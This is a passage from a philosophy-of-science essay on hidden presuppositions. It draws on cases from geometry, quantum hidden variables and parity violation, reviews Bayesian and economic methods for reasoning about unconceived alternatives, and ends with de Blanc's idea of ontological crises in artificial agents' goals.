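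In the nineteenth century Carl Friedrich Gauss, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed these consequences as a geometry in its own right. Mathematicians began to accept it around 1868, when they could show that it was as consistent as Euclid's. One way to show this is to draw a circle on ordinary paper and treat only the points inside it as points and only its chords as lines, with a special rule for measuring distances and angles. All of Euclid's other assumptions hold, but the fifth postulate fails, because through a point not on a given chord we can draw many chords that don't meet it inside the circle. Any contradiction in the new geometry would also be a contradiction in Euclid's. So if Euclid's geometry is consistent, nobody can prove the fifth postulate from the others.

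Saccheri and Lambert could not show this by their own methods. Failing to find a contradiction for years is some evidence that none exists, but it isn't a proof. The circle shows that the postulate is independent of Euclid's other assumptions, so a geometer may accept or deny it. It does not show that the postulate is false of physical space.

Geometers began this search by applying their own standard of proof, not because of a measurement that Euclid's theory couldn't explain. They had no rival geometry of the plane. (Ancient mathematicians had worked out the geometry of the sphere, where the angles are obtuse, but its "straight lines" meet twice.) They picked out the right postulate, and for good reasons. However, Proclus and Saccheri doubted only whether Euclid was entitled to assume it without proof. They were sure it was true and tried to prove it, which cannot be done.

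The case also complicates Feyerabend's contrast between analysing an assumption and comparing it with a rival. Saccheri analysed the postulate by supposing it false and working out what followed. He proved many of the rival geometry's theorems this way, though he did not recognise it as a rival.

### Hermann and von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that no hidden-variable theory could be right unless quantum mechanics was false.

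He relied on a rule about averages. Let Exp(R) be the average result of measuring a quantity R on many systems prepared in the same way. Then for any quantities R and S and any numbers a and b,

Exp(aR + bS) = a Exp(R) + b Exp(S)

The rule that averages add is trivial in everyday cases. If households spend an average of £800 on rent and £100 on heating, they spend an average of £900 on the two together. But von Neumann also applied the rule to quantities that nobody can measure together, where it is much less obvious.

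An electron's spin is an example. In suitable units, measuring its vertical spin Z always gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring its horizontal spin X. Nobody can measure both at once. Measuring X + Z takes a third experiment, with the apparatus tilted at 45 degrees, and the result is always +√2 or −√2. The average of X + Z still equals the average of X plus the average of Z. If all the electrons have Z = +1, then X averages 0 and X + Z averages 1.

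Suppose that hidden variables fix all three results for a single electron. The average for that electron is the fixed result, so if the rule applies to it, +√2 or −√2 must be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1. But such a sum can only be 2, 0 or −2. Hidden variables are therefore impossible if the rule holds for individual electrons, but quantum mechanics implies only that it holds for averages over many.

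Grete Hermann, a philosopher trained in mathematics, published this objection in 1935. According to *Hidden Variables* (2024), she was defending the view that any scientific account of the world needs causality. She went through the proof and asked what justified each step. In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) translate her as writing that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She agreed that the rule holds for all the systems in a given quantum state taken together, but it doesn't follow that it holds for a smaller group of them that share some new feature. Assuming that it does means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove.

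Hermann also considered the reply that hidden variables would not fit the mathematics of quantum mechanics. She answered that the success of the mathematics so far does not show that undiscovered laws must have the same structure. This is close to the worry about unconceived alternatives that Stanford published some seventy years later.

Almost nobody noticed Hermann's objection. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists kept citing von Neumann's proof for nearly thirty more years, and *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes its wide acceptance to his reputation. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variables theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. It was an example of what the proof was supposed to exclude, and physicists began to publish papers about where the proof went wrong. The most influential critic was John Bell, who made Hermann's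 objection in 1966 without knowing of her work. He called the additivity of averages "a quite peculiar property" of quantum states, and saw no reason to demand it of the hypothetical states in which every result is fixed.

Philosophers of physics still dispute whether von Neumann made a mistake. Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks argue that he used the additivity rule for averages to define what "R + S" means when nobody can measure R and S together. A definition can't be a false assumption, so on this reading Hermann and Bell misunderstood him. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann had another way to define the sum. He assumed that every physical quantity corresponds to a mathematical object called an operator, and operators can always be added. Once the sum is defined this way, the additivity rule is a further claim that may be false. Their reply is convincing about the logic of the proof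 but less convincing about what von Neumann had in mind. The dispute matters little for an audit, because the proof doesn't exclude Bohm's theory on either reading.

Hermann's success counts against the ranking claim. Von Neumann had stated four assumptions, and he thought that if hidden variables existed, the two about operators would have to be given up. Hermann singled out a different one, gave her reason, and was right according to Mermin and Schack's analysis. She did this 17 years before Bohm's theory, although Louis de Broglie had presented a similar theory in 1927 and then dropped it. It helped that von Neumann had written down his assumptions, which gave her a short list to check. She showed only that his proof gave no reason to stop looking for a hidden-variables theory, and did not predict that anyone would find a successful one.

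### Parity in weak interactions

Until 1957, nearly all physicists believed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right. If they were right, a film of an experiment seen in a mirror would show something that could also happen without the mirror. In quantum mechanics this symmetry leads to a conservation law. Each particle has a parity of +1 or −1, and the product of the parities should be the same before and after any process.

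By 1956 this law had led to a puzzle about two particles, the theta and the tau. The theta decayed into two pions and the tau into three, and each pion has parity −1. Leaving aside the pions' motion, which physicists had to check separately, the theta therefore needed parity +1 and the tau −1, so they had to be different particles. But their masses agreed to within a fraction of a per cent, and their lifetimes to within the experimental error of about 20 per cent, which was not expected of different particles.

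Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang first tried to save the law by suggesting that particles of this kind come in pairs with opposite parities. At a conference in April 1956, Richard Feynman passed on Martin Block's question of whether the theta and tau could be a single particle with no definite parity. *Mirror particles and mirror matter* quotes the record of the meeting, in which Yang replied that he and Lee had looked into this without reaching any definite conclusions.

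That spring they reviewed the evidence for parity conservation. The theta and tau decay by the weak interaction, the force that also causes beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, Lee and Yang (1956) reported that experiments had confirmed parity conservation very accurately for the strong and electromagnetic forces, but that for the weak interaction it was "only an extrapolated hypothesis unsupported by experimental evidence".

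This was surprising, because physicists had been studying beta decay for decades. To see whether any of those experiments bore on parity, Lee and Yang wrote down the usual five terms in the theory of beta decay and added five more that violate mirror symmetry. In simplified form, with C for the strength of the usual terms and C′ for the strength of the new ones, every quantity that experimenters had measured depended on

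|C|² + |C′|²

A given result could therefore come from the usual terms alone or from a mixture of usual and new terms. As with the weather reports in Z-land, the data could not distinguish the two cases. To detect the new terms, an experimenter had to measure a quantity that depends on the product CC′. Such a quantity had to change sign in a mirror, like one that combines the direction of a nucleus's spin with the direction in which an electron leaves it.

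Suppose a nucleus spins anticlockwise when seen from above and tends to emit its electron downwards. Its reflection in a wall mirror spins clockwise and also tends to emit downwards. Turned upside down, the reflection spins anticlockwise but tends to emit upwards. A law that treats the nucleus and its mirror image alike must therefore let an anticlockwise nucleus emit electrons equally often in both directions. Lee and Yang proposed testing this by lining up the spins of many cobalt-60 nuclei and counting the electrons emitted in each direction.

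Chien-Shiung Wu, an expert on beta decay at Columbia University, carried out the experiment with a group at the National Bureau of Standards. In *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) describe placing a thin layer of cobalt-60 on a crystal and cooling it until a magnetic field could align the nuclei. They counted electrons above the crystal with the field pointing up and then down. If θ is the angle between the spin and the electron's path, the number of electrons per unit of solid angle varies as

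1 + α cos θ

Mirror symmetry requires α to be zero. Wu's group estimated it at about −0.4 for electrons travelling at six-tenths of the speed of light, which means that more than twice as many left directly against the spin as directly along it. The effect disappeared over about six minutes as the crystal warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. It was also absent in a control sample whose cobalt had not been cold enough to align. Within days, a second group at Columbia found a similar asymmetry in the decay of muons.

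Few physicists had expected this. Franklin recounts in *The Violation of Parity Conservation* (2005) that Feynman bet against it, although he had raised the question himself, and that Felix Bloch offered to bet his hat. Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he did not believe "the Lord is a weak left-hander". In the 1930s Pauli had also rejected an equation proposed by Hermann Weyl because it was not mirror-symmetric. Kinoshita points out in *Everyone Makes Mistakes* that the corresponding theory of the neutrino became the favoured one after the experiments. So part of a rival theory already existed, and physicists had dismissed it because it denied the presupposition.

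### What an anomaly can do

Lee and Yang had no finished theory of a world that distinguishes left from right, but they had an anomaly, an observation that the accepted theory could not easily explain. In his Nobel lecture, *The law of parity conservation and other symmetry laws of physics*, Yang (1957) compared physicists at that time to a man in a dark room who knows there is a door somewhere but not in which direction. He said that giving up a symmetry of space had not appealed to them, and that frustration with other solutions drove them to it. Einstein had similarly turned to the concept of time after his other ideas failed.

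An anomaly can therefore give people a reason to search without showing them what to examine. Lee and Yang found where to look by asking which assumptions behind the puzzle had never been tested. They still needed something to contrast with the law, since they could not have shown that the old experiments were uninformative without writing down the five extra terms. But those terms were only a general way of denying the law, and did not explain why it should fail or predict by how much.

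An earlier anomaly about parity had led nowhere. In 1928 Richard Cox and two colleagues scattered electrons from radium off two gold targets in succession and found a difference between left and right. Cox's student Carl Chase found it more consistently with better equipment. Franklin concludes that these experiments were the first to show that parity fails, though the published papers apparently reported the asymmetry in the wrong direction. Nobody saw what the experiments implied, and one of Cox's colleagues later described their own understanding of parity as "nearly nil". Other physicists repeated the work with electrons from hot filaments, which do not show the effect, and were more interested in testing a different prediction about scattering.

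Lightman and Gingerich argue in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* that scientists recognise some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. In Ptolemy's astronomy, for instance, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always come closest to the Earth when they are opposite the sun. Ptolemy had to choose the planets' speeds to make this happen, whereas in Copernicus's system it follows from the geometry. According to Lightman and Gingerich, Gemma Frisius was the first to remark on this oddity, a generation after Copernicus. If all anomalies were like this, they could never help people find presuppositions without a rival theory, because people would need the rival to see the anomalies.

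Ptolemy's theory fitted the positions of the planets and merely left a coincidence unexplained, whereas physicists in 1956 had two arguments with opposite conclusions about whether the theta and tau were one particle. They could see this conflict without a new theory. Because one of the arguments explicitly used parity conservation as a premise, anyone who checked its steps would come across the law. Cox's result, by contrast, did not conflict with any argument in which people had knowingly used parity.

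Scientists can notice a coincidence before anyone has explained it. Lightman and Gingerich also discuss the flatness problem in cosmology, the very precise balance between the universe's expansion and its gravity. Robert Dicke raised the problem in 1969, but most cosmologists took it seriously only after Alan Guth proposed an explanation in 1981. So their evidence that some anomalies are recognized only after they are explained is stronger for communities than for individuals.

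### Suspicions that came to nothing

These three cases are well known because the suspicions turned out to be important. Someone who doubted a sound assumption would probably have left few traces, so famous cases make analysis look more reliable than it is.

An earlier suspicion about a conservation law in the same field had turned out to be wrong. Electrons from beta decay come out with a range of energies, although each nucleus seems to lose a fixed amount. Around 1930, Niels Bohr suggested that energy might not be conserved in these decays. Like Lee and Yang, he had a real anomaly and was questioning a law that physicists had established elsewhere. But Pauli correctly suggested that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, carried off the missing energy. Lee and Yang also wondered in their paper whether there might be a second kind of proton with the opposite handedness, which would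 restore the symmetry overall, but nobody has found one so far.

To estimate how well inquirers choose which presuppositions to doubt, we need lists they drew up before they knew the results. Lee and Yang gave such a list at the end of their paper, where they considered which laws might fail in weak interactions. They judged four secure: the conservation of electric charge, energy, momentum and the number of heavy particles. They found no adequate evidence for another four: the conservation of angular momentum, parity, time-reversal symmetry, and symmetry between particles and antiparticles.

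Three of the four untested laws have since failed. Wu's experiment showed that both parity and the symmetry between particles and antiparticles fail. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found a violation of the two symmetries combined, and a general theorem implies that time-reversal symmetry therefore fails too. Conservation of angular momentum has survived, as have all four laws that Lee and Yang thought secure. A random division of the eight laws into two groups of four would have had a 1 in 14 chance of putting all three failures in the untested group.

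That result is encouraging, but it overstates Lee and Yang's success. The three successes were not independent, because the same theorem requires the three symmetries to hold in combination, so if one fails, at least one other must fail too. This is also only one list, and people remember it because parity failed.

Still, it is evidence against the general form of the ranking claim. Lee and Yang separated the laws by whether anyone had tested them in the kind of process where physicists were now using them, and they could do this without a rival theory. Finding that a law is untested in this way is different from judging it to be probably false, and *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025) points out that they did not claim that parity fails. But they knew which laws to test first and could describe experiments to do so.

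The same criterion would have wrongly cast suspicion on energy conservation in 1930. But a mistaken doubt does little harm if an experiment can settle it. Neither Poincaré in 1898 nor Hermann in 1935 could propose such an experiment. For assumptions like the ones they questioned, it matters much more whether an inquirer can tell in advance which doubts are worth pursuing.

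## Estimating what one has not thought of

Unlike Lee and Yang, who could name the laws they doubted, someone who suspects that her theory has an unconceived alternative cannot say what it is. She may suspect this because she is persuaded by Stanford's argument that scientists miss serious alternatives. She may still want to know how likely it is that she has missed something, and how much less she should trust her present theories as a result. Statisticians and economists have developed several methods for reasoning about possibilities that nobody has listed, but most were designed for easier cases than a hidden presupposition.

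### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes' theorem needs a complete list of hypotheses, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which Barnard objected to his fellow statistician Leonard Savage that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Savage answered that we can always complete the list by adding "something else". Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis, meaning that none of the theories considered so far is true.

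Doctors use a catch-all hypothesis when they allow that a patient may have a disease they don't know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* uses this example to explain how a list of hypotheses can grow. When researchers discover a new disease, doctors add it to the list of possible diagnoses, and the catch-all then covers only the diseases that are still unknown.

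To apply Bayes' theorem, we need two numbers for each hypothesis. One is its prior, which is its probability before the evidence comes in. The other is its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The likelihood is the main problem for the catch-all. If C is the catch-all and H₃, H₄ and so on are the theories nobody has thought of, then

P(E | C) = P(E | H₃) P(H₃ | C) + P(E | H₄) P(H₄ | C) + …

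and we can't fill in a single term on the right. The philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out that the theories in the catch-all often include brilliant future discoveries, and that some of these would make the present evidence certain. But this tells us nothing about the average over all of them. To estimate that, he thought, we would have to guess the future history of science.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose theory A has a prior of 0.6, theory B has 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.1. The evidence has a probability of 0.5 if A is true, 0.1 if B is true, and some unknown value x if neither is. Then

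P(A | E) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1x) = 0.30 / (0.33 + 0.1x)

A's probability after the evidence is 0.91 if x is 0 and 0.70 if x is 1. So A is more likely than not whatever x is, but someone who needs a probability of at least 0.8 to act on A can't tell whether to act. The ratio between A and B, however, doesn't depend on x, since A is always exactly ten times as probable as B. Salmon therefore recommended comparing theories with each other and leaving out the catch-all. This is good advice for choosing between A and B, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether either is true.

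The catch-all's prior of 0.1 was also arbitrary. If we raise it to 0.5 and keep A twice as probable as B, A's final probability can be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.91. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reports that Abner Shimony, another philosopher of science, suggested giving the catch-all no number at all. His rule for priors was that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a high enough probability to have a chance of acceptance. Shimony explains in *Vindication* that we can judge whether a proposal is serious partly by whether it arose in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses before. We can't apply this test to a hypothesis that nobody has proposed.

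John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, and he worried that this would leave too little probability for later ones. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth new theory begins with a prior of about 1 in 10,000, merely because it arrived late. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's prior unspecified. They accept that an inquirer can then say how probable a theory is only on the assumption that the true theory is on her list.

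### When the evidence gives a warning

Sometimes an inquirer can tell from her data that her list of hypotheses is too short. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five test positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If she gave the two hypotheses equal priors, she should now be almost certain, by Bayes' theorem, that the kitchen is careless. But five positives were very improbable on either hypothesis, and this leads her to think of a third, that her test strips are contaminated and would react to anything.

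If she had kept just 1 per cent for a catch-all and divided the rest equally, the probability after the tests that the kitchen is careless could be anything from nearly 1 to less than 0.02, depending on x. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) examine this problem in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*. An alternative to T with a tiny prior can matter more than all the plausible ones if it makes the evidence much more probable than they do, so Bayesians cannot always estimate the likelihood of "T is false" by considering only the plausible alternatives.

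Low probability alone is not a warning, because any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a chance of about 1 in a million. The inspector was right to be suspicious because she could easily have obtained a less surprising result, such as no infected dishes.

Many hidden presuppositions produce no such warning. In Z-land, for example, every weather observation is just as probable on the local view as on the correct one.

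A catch-all, as people would naturally word it, may also fail to cover a presupposition failure. Barnard's discussion includes the example of the melting point of californium, an artificial element. A chemist could list some possible temperatures and add "some other temperature", but even this catch-all would be wrong if the concept of a melting point did not apply to californium. Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework has a similar limit. Their catch-all covers every way of assigning probabilities to a fixed set of possible observations, and they say that changing this set would be more radical. Special relativity changed what it means to report that two distant events were simultaneous, so physicists had to change how they described the evidence as well as how they explained it.

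### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Someone who uses a catch-all at least realises that her list may be incomplete. Economists also want to describe people to whom a possibility has never occurred, because such people write contracts that don't cover everything that can go wrong. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and doesn't know that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. Because the possibility has never occurred to him, he also doesn't know that he doesn't know.

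Economists usually represent uncertainty with a set of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. A person knows an event if it happens in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model could also represent unawareness, and proposed three axioms that unawareness should satisfy:

- Plausibility: if someone is unaware of an event, she does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she does not know.
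- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The homeowner seems to satisfy all three. Dekel and colleagues add a standard assumption called necessitation, under which people know all tautologies (statements true in all states). They prove that anyone who satisfies all four conditions is aware of everything.

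The proof is short. Suppose the homeowner is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, he is unaware of his unawareness. By plausibility, he therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know he is unaware. But KU introspection implies that there is no state in which he knows he is unaware. "He does not know that he is unaware" is thus true in every state, so it counts as a tautology, and by necessitation he knows it. This contradicts the earlier step. In symbols, let U(E) be the set of states in which he is unaware of event E, K the corresponding operation for knowledge, ¬ "not", and Ω the set of all states:

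U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

It doesn't help to replace necessitation with monotonicity, the assumption that anyone who knows an event also knows whatever follows from it. Someone who is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try a much weaker form of necessitation, on which people know trivial truths, such as "if it is raining, it is raining", only about matters they are aware of. Anyone who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything.

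The trouble comes from using the same states both as the economist's complete descriptions of how the world might be and as the possibilities the homeowner sees. A complete description specifies whether the regulations allow the driveway, but the homeowner hasn't thought of that question. The model also treats any two statements that are true in the same states as the same event, so it can't distinguish "if it is raining, it is raining", which the homeowner knows, from a statement about his unawareness of the regulations, which he couldn't formulate.

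Some theorists blame the axioms rather than the states. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that anyone who is unaware of something will violate necessitation, so economists can't use that assumption to reject the standard model. Rathke replaces necessitation with a revised version that allows unawareness. This is reasonable, since it is odd to demand that a person know every tautology, including those about things she has never thought of. But it also means accepting that the person cannot fully understand the model that describes her, which is the main lesson of the theorem.

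Dekel and colleagues sketched a different solution, in which the agent has her own subjective states and some statements are neither true nor false in them. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) developed a more general model for several people. It has separate sets of states, ordered by how much their vocabulary can express. For Z-land, a poor set would contain only "raining" and "not raining", while a richer set would distinguish rain in the valley from rain on the coast. The true state belongs to the richer set, but the people of Z-land consider only states in the poor one. They know plenty about their weather but are unaware of rain on the coast, because they have no way to describe it.

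A traveller who uses the richer set can know exactly what the people of Z-land are unaware of, although they can't know this themselves. KU introspection rules out only a person's knowledge of her own unawareness. So a model of this kind allows outsiders to find what an auditor working alone would miss, provided their vocabulary covers what the auditor's leaves out.

### Knowing that something is missing

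A person can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a dog. Both animals are silent, so Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, but Watson doesn't notice that the silence means anything. One standard model then seems to imply that Watson is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder but aware that he is unaware of it. Dekel and colleagues find this absurd, though they think Watson might well know that he is missing something.

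A formal model has to be able to express "there is something I am unaware of" without specifying what it is. The logicians Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo did this by letting their agents make general statements about propositions, just as "some number is prime" is a general statement about numbers. In later work on what they call awareness of unawareness, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø instead added an outcome that amounts to "none of the above". The agent's choices then reveal how likely she thinks she is to meet an outcome she can't yet describe, and how good or bad she expects it to be.

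Homeowners who set aside 10 per cent of a building budget for surprises can't say what the money will be spent on, but they can base the figure on how much builders' earlier projects ran over budget. Physicists in 1900 had no comparable record for estimating the chance of unforeseen problems with the concept of time. Kyle Stanford's history of theories that earlier scientists failed to think of is perhaps the nearest thing to such a record, but its cases are few and hard to count.

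### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose an inquirer does become aware of a new possibility. She now has to decide what to do with her old probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the ratios between them should stay the same. If A and B are two possibilities she was already considering, then

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

For example, a doctor gives a probability of 0.8 to a rash being measles and 0.2 to it being an allergy. She then reads about a newly identified virus that also causes rashes, and gives it a probability of 0.25. The rule requires the other two to share the remaining 0.75 in their original ratio of 4 to 1, so measles gets 0.60 and an allergy gets 0.15. It doesn't determine how much probability the virus should get. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it preserves the ratios among the old possibilities when new ones are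 added, as ordinary Bayesian learning does for the remaining possibilities when others are removed.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, including the assumption that a person's ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on which other options she is considering. Wenmackers and Romeijn reach a very similar rule from the catch-all. Under their rule, when the food inspector adds the hypothesis of contaminated strips with the same prior as the other two, it becomes 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. A careless kitchen remains about 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.

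That last figure shows what goes wrong if we apply the rule carelessly. Contaminated strips would test positive in any kitchen, so if the strips are contaminated, the inspector has learned nothing about this one. Suppose she gives contamination a prior of only 1 per cent and thinks it equally likely in careful and careless kitchens. Once she takes the five positives into account, a careless kitchen is only about 1.03 times as probable as a careful one. She is therefore right to give up the ratio of more than three million to one that she held before she thought of contamination.

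Defenders of the rule can reply that the inspector was really comparing "careless, with working strips" with "careful, with working strips", rather than plain "careless" with "careful", and that the ratio between those two has not changed. This reply works only if her old hypotheses already include the assumption that the strips work, and she can include it only after she has noticed it. Until then she will attach the three million to the plain statement that the kitchen is careless, and the rule includes no check against this.

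Philosophers such as Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have also criticised reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory so that a discovery can rule out possibilities the agent had taken seriously. A chemist who learned about oxygen, for instance, could then rule out phlogiston instead of keeping the old ratios between its probability and those of the other possibilities.

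### Arguing from a failed search

Scientists sometimes say that a theory is probably right because nobody can think of another. Stanford's objection to eliminative inference applies to this argument too, but a long, unsuccessful search for alternatives may be evidence that few exist. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) sets out conditions under which such a search does provide that evidence.

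"The No Alternatives Argument" (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2015) treats the number of alternatives to a theory as uncertain. Its main assumptions are that a theory with fewer alternatives is more likely to be empirically adequate, meaning it fits the observations, including future ones; that scientists are more likely to find an alternative if there are more of them; and that a failed search affects the theory's probability only by changing our estimate of how many alternatives exist. Under these and some technical conditions, failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is empirically adequate.

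How much it rises depends on how good the search was. Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or nine, and we think these equally likely. If there are none, the theory is right. If there are nine, it has a 1 in 10 chance. Its probability before the search is therefore 0.55. Now scientists look for alternatives and find none:

| Chance of finding nothing if nine alternatives exist | Probability of the theory after the search |
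|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.85 |
| 80 per cent | 0.60 |
| 100 per cent | 0.55 |

The bottom row matters most for hidden presuppositions. If stating an alternative takes a concept that the searchers lack, they will find nothing however many alternatives there are, so their failure is no evidence that none exist. Stanford's examples suggest that scientists are often near the bottom of the table. Hardly anyone had looked for an alternative to absolute time by 1890, so someone who argued then that two centuries of physics had produced none would have had little evidence that none existed.

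The result also depends on the prior probabilities. If we think there is only a 1 per cent chance that the theory has no alternatives, even the good search in the top row raises the theory's probability only from 0.11 to 0.14. Tushar Menon objects that the argument makes a significant difference only if we choose implausible priors. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the priors it needs are reasonable in a successful field of research. If so, most of the support comes from the field's past success, which the theories Stanford discusses also had.

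Other critics have examined the proof itself. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general version of the theorem and identifies an assumption of the original proof, that the number of alternatives does not depend on how complex the problem is. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that a theory can gain support without new observations. This objection seems too strong, because a failed search is an observation about scientists, and we often rely on such observations. If fifty people have looked for a lost key in a small room, it is probably somewhere else. But we can infer this because we know the size of the room and what a key looks like, and we lack that kind of knowledge about unconceived theories.

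### Counting what turned up only once

Another method estimates the unseen from the pattern of what people have already seen. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War for breaking codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist traps 200 moths belonging to 30 species, and 12 of those species appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is

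N₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6 per cent

where N₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of moths.

To see why this works, the naturalist can set aside one moth and check whether its species appears among the other 199. The moth counts as new only if it is the sole specimen of its species. This is true of 12 of the 200 moths, so a moth chosen at random would have been new 6 per cent of the time. If the next moth is caught in the same way from the same population, its chance of being new should also be about 6 per cent. The naturalist doesn't need to know how many species exist or what the missing ones look like.

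This is the kind of estimate an auditor would like to have for her presuppositions, but she first has to decide what counts as a kind. Consider six failures:

- Phlogiston and the ether did not exist.
- "Down" and "at the same time" turned out to need a further term.
- Physicists had extended the second law of thermodynamics and the conservation of parity to processes in which nobody had tested them.

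If we count each failure as its own kind, all six kinds appear once, and the estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is 6/6, or 1. If we instead sort the failures into the three general types, each type appears twice, so N₁ is 0 and the estimated probability of a new type is 0. Moths belong to species regardless of what a naturalist wants to prove, but there is no equally settled way to sort presuppositions.

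The method also assumes that observations are independent draws from a stable source. But we can record a presupposition's failure only after someone finds it, and people probably find the easier ones first. So even if we agreed on how to sort failures into kinds, the record would not be a random sample of the failures that exist.

In Z-land the method fails for another reason. After thousands of days, the people have seen every local kind of weather many times, so the estimated chance of a new kind is close to zero. That estimate may be quite accurate, because tomorrow will probably bring rain or sun. But the method counts kinds of weather, and the dependence of weather on place is not one of them, so more days in the same valley would never add it to the count.

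The Good-Turing estimate can still serve a modest purpose, which is to help decide whether to ask more people. Suppose an auditor asks several people to list the presuppositions of "person" and collects 60 entries, including 9 presuppositions that appear only once. The chance that another entry from a similar person would be new is then roughly 15 per cent, so it is worth asking a few more people. If the figure falls to 1 per cent, she has nearly exhausted what people like these will mention, though they may all be missing the same presupposition.

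### Whether a list can be known to be complete

People can sometimes prove that a list is complete. Euclid ended the *Elements* by arguing that there are only five regular solids, one of which is the cube. At least three faces must meet at each corner, and the angles meeting there must add up to less than 360 degrees. This leaves only three, four or five triangles, three squares, or three pentagons at each corner.

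Euclid listed five regular solids, taking for granted that a regular solid bulges outwards everywhere, a property now called convexity. But in 1619 Johannes Kepler described two star-shaped solids with equal regular faces that pass through one another, and Louis Poinsot added two more in 1809. If we add the word "convex" to the definition, Euclid's list is complete, and anyone who accepts the rest of his geometry can check the proof. We can't prove in the same way that the corrected definition states every assumption people made when they spoke of regular solids.

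So the completeness claim still stands for concepts that people apply to the world, though it is too strong for a formal system whose users care only about its stated rules. The models of unawareness support it, since they allow an agent to know that something is missing but never which particular thing. None of the estimates removes this limit, because each depends on a judgment about how well the missing thing would fit the data, how easy it would be to find, or what would count as another thing of the same sort.

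Knowing that something is missing can still be useful, but how useful depends on how much else one knows about it. The inspector knew that the missing explanation had to make five positive tests likely, which was enough to lead her to the strips. Someone who knows only that all her theories may be wrong has to lower her confidence in all of them by the same proportion, which gives her no reason to examine one presupposition before another. Knowing this can still affect what she does if she has an option that turns out tolerably whichever theory is true.

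The homeowner's 10 per cent is an option of that kind, because the money can pay for moving a driveway or for anything else that goes wrong. There is no obvious equivalent for concepts. Suppose a contract requires two distant events to happen at the same time, and the parties discover that they were relying on different frames of reference. Having reserved some probability for "something else" will not settle whether anyone has broken the contract.

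## Goals stated in concepts that may fail

The parties to that contract could go to a judge, who would ask what they had been trying to achieve. An artificial agent may have nobody to ask, and its designers may have given it the goal as a formula.

In decision theory, an agent chooses an action by using a model of its environment to predict the results of each option, and then rating those results. The rule that does the rating is a utility function. If O is the set of states that the model can describe, then the utility function assigns a number to each of them:

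U: O → ℝ

The function takes states of the model as input rather than states of the world, so it gives no number to anything the model can't represent.

### When an agent replaces its model

An agent that learns may replace its model of the world with a better one in which its old goal may have no meaning. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and says the agent must resolve it before it can plan anything. He imagines an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature and uses a model from classical physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can now predict outcomes more accurately, but it can't tell which ones meet its goal.

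Physicists did find a way to define temperature in quantum theory, so this crisis has a solution. But finding it took theoretical work, and the old definition didn't contain the answer.

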